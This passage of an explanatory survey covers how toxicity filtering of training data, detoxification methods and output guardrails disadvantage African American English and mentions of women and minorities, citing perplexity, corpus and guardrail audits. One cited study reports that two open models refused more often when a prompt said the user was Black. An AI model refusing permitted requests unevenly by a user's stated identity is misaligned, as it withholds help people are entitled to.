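| Word list only, then fine-tuned on text filtered with all trigger phrases | 61.89% | 0.80 |

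The likelihood filter lowered toxicity more than the word list alone, with almost no loss of LAMBADA accuracy. Puzzlingly, accuracy was five points higher than the 62.19% obtained with the word list alone, even though the researchers applied the likelihood filter after the word list and so removed more text. They took the increase as a sign of a higher-quality corpus, but with one model per condition, it could also reflect some other difference between the training runs. A single trigger phrase, about "social justice warriors", gave a lower maximum toxicity (0.75) than all the phrases together, which also suggests that small differences here are noise.

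The fine-tuned model had already trained on text without the likelihood filter, and 30,000 further steps on the filtered text lowered its maximum toxicity to 0.80. Training from scratch on the filtered text took 360,000 steps and reached 0.78. On this measure, a developer who fine-tunes an existing model on filtered text could get nearly all of the benefit of filtering from the start, with a twelfth as many steps on that text.

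Ngo and colleagues also tested whether filtered models do worse on benchmarks because the benchmarks themselves contain toxic text. They found that 2.3% of the examples in lm1b, a standard collection of news sentences for testing language models, contained words from their list, and some of these examples were openly hateful. A model trained without such language would be expected to predict them badly. But when they removed these examples from the test, the model trained on filtered text still had a perplexity about 10% higher than the unfiltered model, the same gap as before. Filtering had therefore also made the model worse at predicting text without those words.

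The filter also requires a fairly large model already trained on unfiltered text, because models with 128 million and 355 million parameters could not reliably find the targeted documents. Phrases about sexism and homophobia worked less well than phrases about politics, perhaps because the corpus contained so much news. The researchers acknowledge that whoever writes the phrases decides what is removed, so a government or company could remove its opponents' arguments from the training data. They did not measure how much AAE the filter removed, so it is unknown whether a method without toxicity labels is any fairer to the dialect.

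## Fine-tuning and steering methods tested on African American English

Filtering C4 by toxicity score raised the models' loss more on African American English than on White-Aligned English. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a similar bias in methods that don't change the pretraining data. They detoxified GPT-2 medium in four ways: further training on non-toxic comments, the steering methods PPLM and GeDi, and output filtering, which draws ten continuations and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

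All four methods used the same labelled data, a collection of reader comments called Civil Comments. Xu and colleagues dropped the comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, because the annotators disagreed about them. A harmless comment in African American English that most annotators misread as toxic would still have counted as toxic.

### How DAPT and GeDi work

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues a model's training on new text, as Gehman and colleagues did with GPT-2. Here, the new text is the non-toxic comments. Training raises the probability of the words in these comments, which makes other words less probable because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. It doesn't penalise insults directly. The method relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something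 new.

Fine-tuning makes the model less likely to produce words that are missing from the new text, whether or not they are toxic. If annotators labelled many African American English comments toxic, leaving those comments out of the training text would remove words such as "finna" (about to) along with slurs, and the model would become less likely to produce either.

GeDi steers a large model with a smaller one. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained the smaller model on text with a marker in front that gives its class, such as toxic or non-toxic. When the large model is about to write a token, the method takes three steps:

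1. The small model predicts the next token twice, once with the non-toxic marker in front of the text and once with the toxic marker.
2. The program uses Bayes' rule to combine the two predictions. For each possible token, this gives the probability that the text is non-toxic if it continues with that token.
3. The program raises this probability to a power, ω, multiplies it by the large model's own probability for the token, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

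In symbols, the new probability of a token x is proportional to

P(x) · P(non-toxic | x)^ω

where P(x) is the large model's probability. A higher ω means stronger steering.

Suppose the small model gives a dialect word a probability of 0.01 after the non-toxic marker and 0.03 after the toxic one. If both classes start out equally likely and we ignore the method's adjustment for text length, the probability that the text is non-toxic is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 0.25. For a neutral word that is equally probable after both markers, it is 0.5. An ω of 1 therefore halves the dialect word's probability relative to the neutral word's, while the default ω of 30 multiplies it by 0.5³⁰, or roughly one billionth.

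GeDi is fast because it needs only two predictions from its small model to score every possible next token, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to be run on each candidate separately. Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token for the largest GPT-2 on its own, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM.

Comparing the two predictions also cancels out whatever both classes have in common. Krause and colleagues trained a small model on positive and negative film reviews, and it could make a story more cheerful without turning it into a film review. But if annotators labeled text in a dialect toxic more often than text in other English, the dialect does not cancel out, and GeDi treats it as a sign of toxicity.

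### The effect on perplexity

Xu and colleagues tested the models on 2,019 AAE tweets that Groenwold and colleagues had published in 2020. Each tweet came with a standard English version written by a crowdworker, which Xu and colleagues used as the WAE text. The two versions have the same meaning, so a difference between them should mostly reflect the dialect. Xu and colleagues also collected 1,000 tweets with identity mentions such as "lesbian", "Mexican" or "Muslim". They used Perspective to separate toxic tweets from non-toxic ones.

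Perplexity rose substantially on toxic tweets, as intended. It also rose on non-toxic WAE tweets, and rose more on non-toxic tweets that were in AAE or mentioned identities. PPLM, for example, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic WAE tweets (an increase of 0.74 in loss per token) and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets with identity mentions (an increase of 1.46). The tests may understate the problem, because using Perspective to choose the non-toxic tweets would have excluded harmless ones that it misclassified as toxic, and the detoxified models may handle these worst.

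GeDi's default steering strength, ω = 30, made perplexity almost infinite, so the main comparison used 0.3. At that strength, the dialect word in the example above would become only 19% less probable relative to the neutral word. Xu and colleagues then varied ω. Without steering, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE. With strong steering, it was almost 400 times as high, meaning the gap in loss per token rose from 1.1 to 6.0.

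Perplexity rises sharply when a model assigns almost no probability to a few words, so a ratio of 400 doesn't mean that the model writes text that is 400 times worse. If one token in 20 became a billion times less probable and the other 19 predictions stayed the same, perplexity would nearly triple. The ratio is good evidence that strong steering affects AAE far more than WAE, but people would have to read the output to judge its quality.

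This test omitted output filtering because filtering leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Welbl and colleagues' proof about rejection sampling implies that perplexity would have been a poor test of filtering's fairness anyway.

### What crowdworkers preferred

For the human evaluation, Xu and colleagues used the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets as prompts. Crowdworkers saw each prompt with two 30-token continuations, one from the original GPT-2 medium and one from a randomly chosen detoxified version. For each pair, three workers chose which continuation was less toxic, which was more fluent, which was more relevant to the prompt and which was closer to its style.

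All four methods reduced toxicity, but output filtering worked poorly because GPT-2 seldom wrote a harmless continuation of a toxic prompt. All the methods except DAPT also made the text less fluent, and more than 80% of annotators found GeDi's continuations less relevant than the original model's.

The ratings for relevance, fluency and style were consistently lower with AAE prompts. Relevance fell most, with workers preferring GeDi's continuation only half as often as with WAE prompts. One pair of prompts describes confronting a man who is disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the WAE version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The AAE version contains a form of the n-word where the WAE version has "guy", which probably made GeDi steer more strongly away from the AAE text.

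The study has several limits:

- Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample for comparing four methods.
- The methods learned from comments, while the tests used tweets. Xu and colleagues attribute some of the loss of quality to this difference.
- They do not report whether the crowdworkers spoke AAE. Workers who didn't may have misjudged which continuation suited an AAE prompt.

These problems make the exact sizes of the gaps uncertain. The overall pattern is more reliable because the perplexity tests and the human ratings both showed more harm to AAE.

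### What the study means for cleaning the training data

*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a later survey, cites this study and Welbl and colleagues' as evidence that "training dataset detoxification leads to the marginalization of minority groups". That fairly describes Welbl and colleagues' results but not Xu and colleagues', because none of the four methods in Xu and colleagues' study removed anything from GPT-2's pretraining text. DAPT comes closest, but it is applied after pretraining.

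The study found that detoxifying the finished model also harms AAE, so it is not evidence that developers should do that instead of filtering the pretraining data.

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to the labels, which mark AAE and identity mentions as toxic too often. Four quite different methods used these labels and produced the same kind of bias, which supports this explanation. However, the researchers did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels. They also did not fine-tune a model on an unfiltered sample of the comments, so some of DAPT's effect could come from training on comments that contain little AAE, regardless of how they were labeled.

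The GeDi results support the explanation better, because GeDi cancels out features common to toxic and non-toxic comments, yet the bias still grew with ω. Unreliable predictions for unfamiliar spellings may have contributed, since a high ω magnifies those too. Biased labels seem likely to harm AAE whether developers apply them to the corpus, the model or its output.

### Harm to speakers and possible remedies

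Xu and colleagues argue that a model that handles AAE badly forces AAE speakers to switch to WAE to get useful answers. They consider this a microaggression that may discourage people from using such systems at all. A model that avoids identity mentions can also make a group seem unmentionable. Their example is Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would discuss Christianity but not Islam. In their view, such avoidance can make people feel ashamed of their identity, and a model that accepts only WAE reinforces the idea that AAE is bad English. They inferred these harms from earlier research and did not study people using the detoxified models.

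Xu and colleagues' main remedy is to improve toxicity data by changing how annotators work or which labels they can choose, though this can make annotation more expensive. Another option is to train classifiers in ways that reduce the influence of biased labels, but Xu and colleagues considered the best methods of 2021 far from perfect.

### How current models treat AAE

The strongest recent evidence comes from *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), which used about 1,200 problems in algorithms, logic, mathematics and planning. Each problem had a standard English version and a version written by AAE speakers. The table shows average accuracy across the four subjects when the models reasoned step by step.

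| Model | Standard English | AAE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 73.7% | 69.3% | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 55.9% | 50.2% | −5.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 66.7% | 65.1% | −1.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 63.9% | 59.7% | −4.2 |

GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 8.9% to 12.0% on African American English (AAE), so a person writing in AAE would get about a third more wrong answers. Two Qwen models also did worse on AAE. Unfamiliar spelling doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a test of smaller models, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while random character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points.

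Much of the problem probably exists before post-training. Yang found that base models, which have only been pretrained, had a loss 0.56 higher on the AAE problems. On the Groenwold tweets, perplexity was typically 2.89 times as high for AAE, close to the threefold gap that Xu and colleagues measured in GPT-2. But Yang trained no models, so these results don't show how much toxicity filtering contributed.

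*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) includes a small test of safety training that compares the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version. The uncensored version was about 1% less accurate on AAE, which gives no sign that safety training had caused the accuracy problem in this model. It also had a stronger tendency to give AAE users simpler explanations.

Other parts of post-training may still favour standard English. Many developers use a reward model, which scores replies so that the main model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on the same conversations in standard English and in machine-translated AAE. The models' agreement with the preferred replies was 4 percentage points lower on average in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When prompts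 were in AAE, all 17 gave higher scores to replies in standard English. Results were mixed with human-written AAE, so some of the bias may be against the machine translations. Yang also found that which replies reward models favoured varied with the subject.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three post-trained models rate the Groenwold tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models generally rated the AAE versions worse, and the gap usually widened when they rated both versions together. Fine-tuning one model to give both versions the same scores reduced the gap for only about half the traits, and the improvement was inconsistent in side-by-side comparisons.

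*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models refused more often when a prompt stated that the user was Black, but almost never refused prompts with an AAE-style instruction. The AAE-style prompts also led to more negative content on sensitive subjects. This suggests that these models' safeguards respond more to mentions of identity than to dialect. However, the AAE-style prompts all used the same artificial instruction beginning with "Yo", so the result may not hold for real AAE.

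Current models also tend to write less AAE than its speakers do. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini to continue 100 excerpts from real AAE conversations. Gemini with reasoning on was the best at identifying AAE features but used the fewest. Writing less AAE isn't always a fault, since some AAE speakers may not want a chatbot to imitate them, but it matters more when a model edits or continues someone's own writing.

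Steering can also make a model more likely to continue AAE text in AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six post-trained models on real AAE tweets, and all six assigned a higher probability to standard English continuations, even after AAE text. The researchers calculated the average difference between each model's internal states for AAE and standard English versions of the same text, then added this difference to the model's internal state at runtime. When asked to choose a continuation for AAE text, Phi-4 picked the AAE option 58.3% of the time, up from 39.3%. The other models improved by similar amounts, and their preference for standard English continuations of standard English text hardly changed. Three AAE speakers from the research team compared steered and unsteered continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better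 match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered one in 9.8%.

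## The C4 word list and African American English in web corpora

Models may handle AAE badly partly because their training data contain so little of it. C4, the web corpus that Welbl and colleagues filtered further, is the best-studied case because researchers can compare it with a version made without its banned-word filter.

### How the list works

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built C4 at Google to train a model called T5, as they describe in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They started with the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and cleaned it with simple rules. They kept only lines ending in a full stop or similar mark, and dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or that a language detector scored as less than 99% likely to be English. Finally, they deleted every page that contained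 any word from a public list of "bad words".

The list comes from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company. According to its *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, staff use the list to filter search suggestions and recommendations. They choose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and say that the answer is subjective. A badly chosen entry removes only one suggestion from a user's search, but C4 drops the whole page where the word appears.

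The list contains slurs and "porn", but also "sex", so the filter would delete an article about sex discrimination law for using that word once. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that one insult on the list was common in a collection of historical newspapers, where it always referred to female dogs or other animals.

Deleting a page for a single match also removes long documents more often than short ones. If a listed word turned up at random, on average once every 5,000 words, a 300-word page would have a 6% chance of containing one and a 3,000-word article would have a 45% chance. The figures for C4 fit this pattern. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the word list, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The list therefore removed 8% of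 the documents but 21% of the text, and the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed.

### What the list removed

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed documents and clustered them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Some of the others consisted of hate speech, so the remaining 69% of the documents weren't all harmless.

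To see whether the list singled out social groups, they searched for 22 kinds of identity mention and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each one and removal:

PMI = ln( P(removed | mention) / P(removed) )

A PMI of zero means that the list removes documents with the mention at the same rate as documents overall. If it removed 8% of all documents but 24% of those containing some word, that word's PMI would be ln 3, or about 1.1.

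Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest values, well above those for race and ethnicity. "Heterosexual" was also among them, which suggests part of the effect comes from pages about sex in general. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removed pages were therefore the kind the list is meant to remove, but a substantial minority were mistakes.

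To classify dialect, Dodge and colleagues used a model that Blodgett and others had built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations. It combines the words in the tweets with census data on race and ethnicity to identify which words are typical of areas where many African Americans, Hispanic Americans or white Americans live. For any text, it estimates the probability of AAE, Hispanic-aligned English, WAE and a fourth category for everything else. Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to its most probable category.

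| Category | Share of documents the list removed |
|---|---|
| AAE | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| WAE | 6.2% |

After filtering, 97.8% of C4 was WAE and 0.07% was AAE.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web corpora with word lists, partly because how offensive a word is depends on who says it. A slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, for example, is less offensive when a Black speaker uses it. They also expected models trained on a corpus filtered this way to do badly on text by and about minorities. They didn't train models to test this, but Welbl and colleagues later found that filtering C4 further by toxicity score raised the loss more on African American English than on White-aligned English.

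### How developers responded

Some developers changed their methods because of these findings. *Scaling Language Models* explains that DeepMind used Google's SafeSearch filter instead of a word list for the web pages it collected itself, although it also trained Gopher on C4. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a corpus whose makers identified adult pages only by their web addresses, partly because C4's list had removed legal and medical pages. They blocked 4.6 million domains and scored other addresses for suspicious words.

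Shutterstock's list is still in use. According to *From Data to Device* (2026), the developers of ELMOD, a small German and English model for phones, applied it in both languages but removed a text only if the proportion of listed words was too high. This solves the problem with long documents, since one listed word in a 3,000-word article makes up only 0.03% of the words. It probably helps less with dialects, because a short text that uses a listed word casually could still exceed the limit.

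### How much AAE the corpora contain

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier to look for AAE, which they call African American Language, in 12 open corpora. They counted a document as AAE if AAE was the most probable category or had a probability above 0.3. The table shows four of the corpora.

| Corpus | Main method of selecting web pages | Share of documents classed as AAE |
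|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Very light filtering, since users are expected to filter it themselves | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | Blocked addresses and simple rules | 0.12% |
| C4 | Word list and simple rules | 0.07% |
| RedPajama | Classifier that looks for pages resembling Wikipedia | 0.007% |

Even in RedPajama-v2, only about one document in 550 is classed as AAE. In RedPajama, it is about one in 14,000. Black Americans made up about 13.6% of the US population in 2022, and *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 80% to 90% of them speak AAE, which would be about 11% to 12% of the population. AAE's share of a web corpus should be lower than that, because much of the English on the web comes from other countries and many AAE speakers use standard English when they write for strangers, but the gap is still very large.

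Deas and colleagues found 447,032 AAE documents in C4 without the word list filter and 280,604 with it. The filter therefore removed 37% of the AAE documents, compared with about 8% of all documents. Dodge and colleagues found a slightly higher figure for AAE documents, 42%, probably because the two teams defined an AAE document differently.

AAE's share of the corpus fell by about a third, from 0.113% to 0.077%. The list removed 166,428 AAE documents, but these were only 0.6% of everything it removed, so a developer who looked just at the total would hardly notice them.

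### Which filters remove AAE

Many newer corpora rely on classifiers instead of word lists, so Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters. They took documents from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, and an equal number rated at least 80% likely to be WAE. They ran every filter on both sets and put the scores on a common scale, where a higher score means the filter is more likely to keep the document.

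Thirteen of the 16 filters gave AAE the lower average score:

- **Toxicity:** the only toxicity filter, a classifier used for the Dolma corpus and trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, was more likely to remove AAE.
- **Language:** the only language filter, which is meant to keep English text, was also more likely to remove AAE.
- **Quality:** 11 of the 14 quality filters were more likely to remove AAE. These filters look for text that resembles a trusted source, such as Wikipedia or books, or that a language model rates as educational or well written. The count treats the four criteria of one rating system as separate filters.

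The result for the toxicity filter agrees with a 2019 study, cited by Sabadin and colleagues, in which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. All five classifiers predicted abuse more often in AAE than in standard English. The results for the other filters matter more in practice, because they show that a developer could drop toxicity filtering and still lose AAE disproportionately.

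The averages don't show how many documents each filter would remove, because that depends on the threshold the developer sets. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and AAE documents score half a standard deviation lower on average than WAE documents. A filter that drops the worst 10% of WAE documents would drop 22% of AAE documents. A filter that keeps only the best 10% of WAE documents would keep less than 4% of AAE documents. The same average difference reduces AAE's share of the corpus much more when the filter keeps only the highest-scoring documents.

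The test also compared documents that may differ in subject as well as dialect. If AAE pages in RedPajama-v2 more often contain song lyrics, for example, a quality filter could score them lower for that reason. Deas and colleagues tested this by running the filters on AAE from three other sources: transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. The kind of text therefore affects what the filters keep, and the 13 results can't all be attributed to dialect alone.

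### How much of this text is really AAE

The dialect classifier was trained on tweets, and its scores depend on subject and vocabulary as well as grammar. Ghimire reproduces some of these scores, including a 97.5% probability of being white-aligned for a tweet that begins "Roll Tide Roll!!!", the slogan of the University of Alabama's football fans. Nothing in the tweet's grammar is typical of white speakers.

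Deas and colleagues therefore asked three AAE speakers with experience in linguistics or language technology to read documents from C4 that the classifier had picked out. Two of them read 420 documents each, and the third read 299. They found features of AAE in fewer than half of the documents. One of the misclassified texts was in Hawaiian Creole, which shares some features with AAE.

Much of the text that did have AAE features was not natural AAE. In the filtered version of C4, the readers thought 51% of these documents were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those seemed machine-generated. The rest included company advertising that borrowed the dialect and forum posts that exaggerated it.

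These figures imply that fewer than a quarter of the 280,604 documents, or about 70,000 (0.02% of C4), are probably by AAE speakers. This is a rough estimate because the classifier will also have missed some AAE, particularly in long documents with only a little of it.

Song lyrics also make up a large part of the AAE text in C4. Deas and colleagues searched the AAE documents for sequences of eight tokens that also appeared in a collection of hip hop lyrics. They found matches in nearly 15% of the documents in C4 without the word list filter and in 12% with it. The true shares are probably higher, because a lyric with a different spelling would not match. Lyrics are a real use of AAE, but they poorly represent how someone would write an everyday request, such as asking a chatbot about a medical bill.

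These errors could have inflated the 37% removal rate if the classifier tends to select documents with swearing and rap lyrics, since the list would remove many of them. But lyrics explain little of the rate. If the shares of 15% and 12% are accurate, the list removed about half of the documents with lyrics and 35% of the others, which is still more than four times the rate for the whole corpus. The readers also found AAE more often in the removed documents than in the kept ones, so the removal rate for real AAE may be higher than 37%.

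### What the list got right and what it missed

The readers also judged whether it would ever be appropriate for a language model to generate each AAE text, and whether the text reinforced stereotypes of AAE or its speakers. Texts judged inappropriate and texts judged to reinforce stereotypes were both more common in the documents that the list had removed, so the list did remove some demeaning material, as its users intended.

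Filtering with the word list also left much objectionable text in C4. The readers judged 28.9% of the remaining AAE texts inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping. Many contained listed words with letters changed or replaced by asterisks, which the filter did not catch.

These two percentages are much less reliable than the figures for dialect. Agreement between the readers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.75 on whether a text had AAE features and 0.62 on whether a native speaker had written it, but only 0.19 on appropriateness and −0.02 on stereotypes, which is no better than chance. The last two scores are based on only about 14 shared texts per pair of readers. Deas and colleagues deliberately left both terms undefined because they wanted the readers' own views. People can reasonably differ about what is demeaning, so another three readers might give quite different percentages.

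### Sources or filters

Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may influence AAE's share of a corpus more than filtering does. Most filters favoured transcripts of natural conversation, but these are rare on the web. The C4 figures support this view for the word list, since AAE would make up only 0.113% of the corpus even without the list.

AAE's share is about 26 times higher in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 than in RedPajama, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to filtering. Two of the three filters that did not favour WAE use Wikipedia as their model of good writing, and one of them appears to be the classifier that RedPajama's makers used. RedPajama also includes computer code and scientific papers, which would lower AAE's share however the web pages were filtered.

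C4's other cleaning rules may also have removed AAE. Dodge and colleagues' least processed version of C4 contains all 1.1 billion pages identified as English. Even without the word list, rules on things such as punctuation, length and duplicates removed about 64% of these pages. Casual writing often lacks full stops, so these rules could have removed more AAE than the word list did. The earlier step that identified English pages may have removed some too, since the language filter that Deas and colleagues tested gave AAE lower scores. Comparing C4 with and without the list can't show either effect, because both versions went through the same steps.

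Current practice makes these other steps more important. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model with openly published training data, describes a pipeline that started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 38.7 billion. The address blocklist removed roughly 1% of the original pool, the English filter 2.5% and the heuristic rules as a whole 76%. The report gives no figures for AAE at each step, so nobody can tell which rules remove the most text in the dialect.

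On present evidence, natural AAE is so scarce on the public web that it can make up only a small share of a corpus, and most filters probably reduce that share further. Haq and Saldías treat models' misjudgment of AAE speakers as a direct result of this shortage. That is plausible, but Deas and colleagues trained no models, so their audit can't show how much a model would improve if its corpus contained more AAE.

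### Whether more AAE would help its speakers

Adding more AAE from the web would also add lyrics, advertising and mockery. A model might then get better at predicting text that the classifier labels as AAE while learning a caricature of how people speak. Deas and colleagues recommend choosing sources with AAE speakers, especially for medical and legal systems, where speakers already face worse treatment.

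Speakers may also want a model to understand AAE without wanting it to reply in AAE. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans familiar with AAE which variety a model should use in seven situations. Participants could choose always AAE, always standard American English, automatic adjustment to the user, a user-controlled switch, or no preference. They tended to prefer standard English in formal settings, particularly for completing emails. In other situations, many wanted to choose the variety themselves, and automatic adjustment was more acceptable in text messages. The study recruited participants through an online research platform, and most had attended college, so other AAE speakers may have different preferences.

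In the second part of the study, 228 Black Americans judged how GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral continued passages of AAE. Each prompt included an instruction to write in AAE and two to five examples. The judges rated the results about as authentic as what real speakers had said, and did not find them mocking or offensive. If these models' training data contained as little AAE as the open corpora do, a small amount can be enough for a model to imitate the dialect when asked. The main reason to include more AAE in training data is to improve understanding, since even recent models still make more mistakes when a problem is written in AAE.

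The most natural AAE occurs in conversations and private messages, which are mostly not on the public web. Collecting them would give developers better text than forum posts and lyrics, but Deas and colleagues warn that doing so without AAE speakers' consent and involvement could endanger their privacy.

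## Data filters and output guardrails applied to the same web sentences

A developer who doesn't filter the training data still has to screen what the model writes. If guardrails flag the same harmless text as data filters do, screening the output instead doesn't avoid those errors. In June 2026, researchers tested for this overlap by running both kinds of system on the same web sentences.

### What developers filter

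Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight ways of keeping harmful text out of the training data. Developers used word lists, lists of web addresses and toxicity classifiers. Some trained only on trusted sources such as Wikipedia, while others collected pages that Reddit users had upvoted or kept pages that resembled a trusted source. Some asked people to help choose the material, and some reported only that they had followed an internal safety policy. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, contained no mention of such filtering.

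Disclosure about data filtering has become worse over time. Developers at first paid no attention to harmful text. Later they published their filtering methods and sometimes their data, as Google did with C4, but most recent reports describe filtering only in general terms.

Two OpenAI documents from late 2026 fit this trend. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It adds that measures against illegal content may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones. The training data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers filtering in one sentence.

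Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model with downloadable weights, is slightly more specific. The company removed "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal data, and plans to add filters for individual harms. In the passage on safety filtering, it doesn't name the tools or give the share of text removed. But it did measure the effect of quality filters on technical text, and found that common rules for removing low-quality web pages would have discarded 80% to 88% of the mathematics, code and science text it had selected from the web. It therefore used separate filters for each subject. A developer could measure the loss of text in a dialect or about a social group in the same way.

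Sexual content is one of the few targets that developers name. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers an earlier model, also lists pornographic content, along with violent content and child sexual abuse material.

### Seven filters and the people they remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 web pages each. They searched the pages for named people and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The table shows the share of mentions each filter removed. The researchers' term "post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

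| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, 0.8 or higher | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
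| Resemblance to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, but this hardly changed the overall balance. Filtering with the Shutterstock list would lower women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The effect on C4 may have been larger, because its makers deleted whole pages, while the researchers removed single sentences. Some of the removal was also intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women in the removed sentences was pornographic actor.

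Some of the matches look like mistakes. The five most common matches for the Hatebase list included "married to" and "of white". The most common match for Shutterstock's list was "dick", which is also a man's first name, and every sentence in this test mentioned a person by name.

The choice of filter also matters because different filters remove different text. Of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged, profanity-check flagged only 35.8%.

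### The filters and guardrails in the 2026 audit

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended the comparison to guardrails. From 102,727 English web pages, they extracted sentences that mention gender or regional origin, either through a word for the group or through a named person listed in Wikidata. They tested four data filters:

- Hatebase is a list of slurs, mostly racist and misogynist.
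- Shutterstock's list, the one used for C4, consists mainly of sexual vocabulary.
- The Dolma classifier is a toxicity filter trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments.
- HateBERT is a language model with further training on posts from Reddit communities that had been banned for abuse.

The three guardrails were similar in size. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses 14 risk categories from the company's usage policy. MD-Judge, from the makers of the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench, uses 66 categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Stranisci and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, which raises Qwen3Guard's flag rates.

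Each guardrail received the sentence as if a user had typed it. The audit therefore shows how guardrails classify web text, and they might behave differently with a chatbot's replies.

### How far the systems agree

Two systems that rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by chance, because both call nearly every sentence safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

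Here p_o is the share of sentences on which the two systems agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. If each system flags 20% of sentences, unrelated verdicts would match on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. If the systems actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.604. Both agreed more with Shutterstock's list of rude words (0.498 for MD-Judge and 0.504 for Qwen3Guard) than with Meta's Llama Guard (0.340 and 0.301). The list and the guardrails all target sexual content, which likely explains the list's agreement with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with every guardrail.

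Guardrails also flag things that toxicity filters aren't designed to find. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% as unsafe. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy. But three quarters of MD-Judge's flags (2,948 sentences) were for "representation and toxicity", which the filters are supposed to cover. Stranisci and colleagues treat these as harmful sentences that the filters missed, but some could be false alarms.

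### Which mentions they flagged

In the audit, all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often than mentions of cisgender people and men.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
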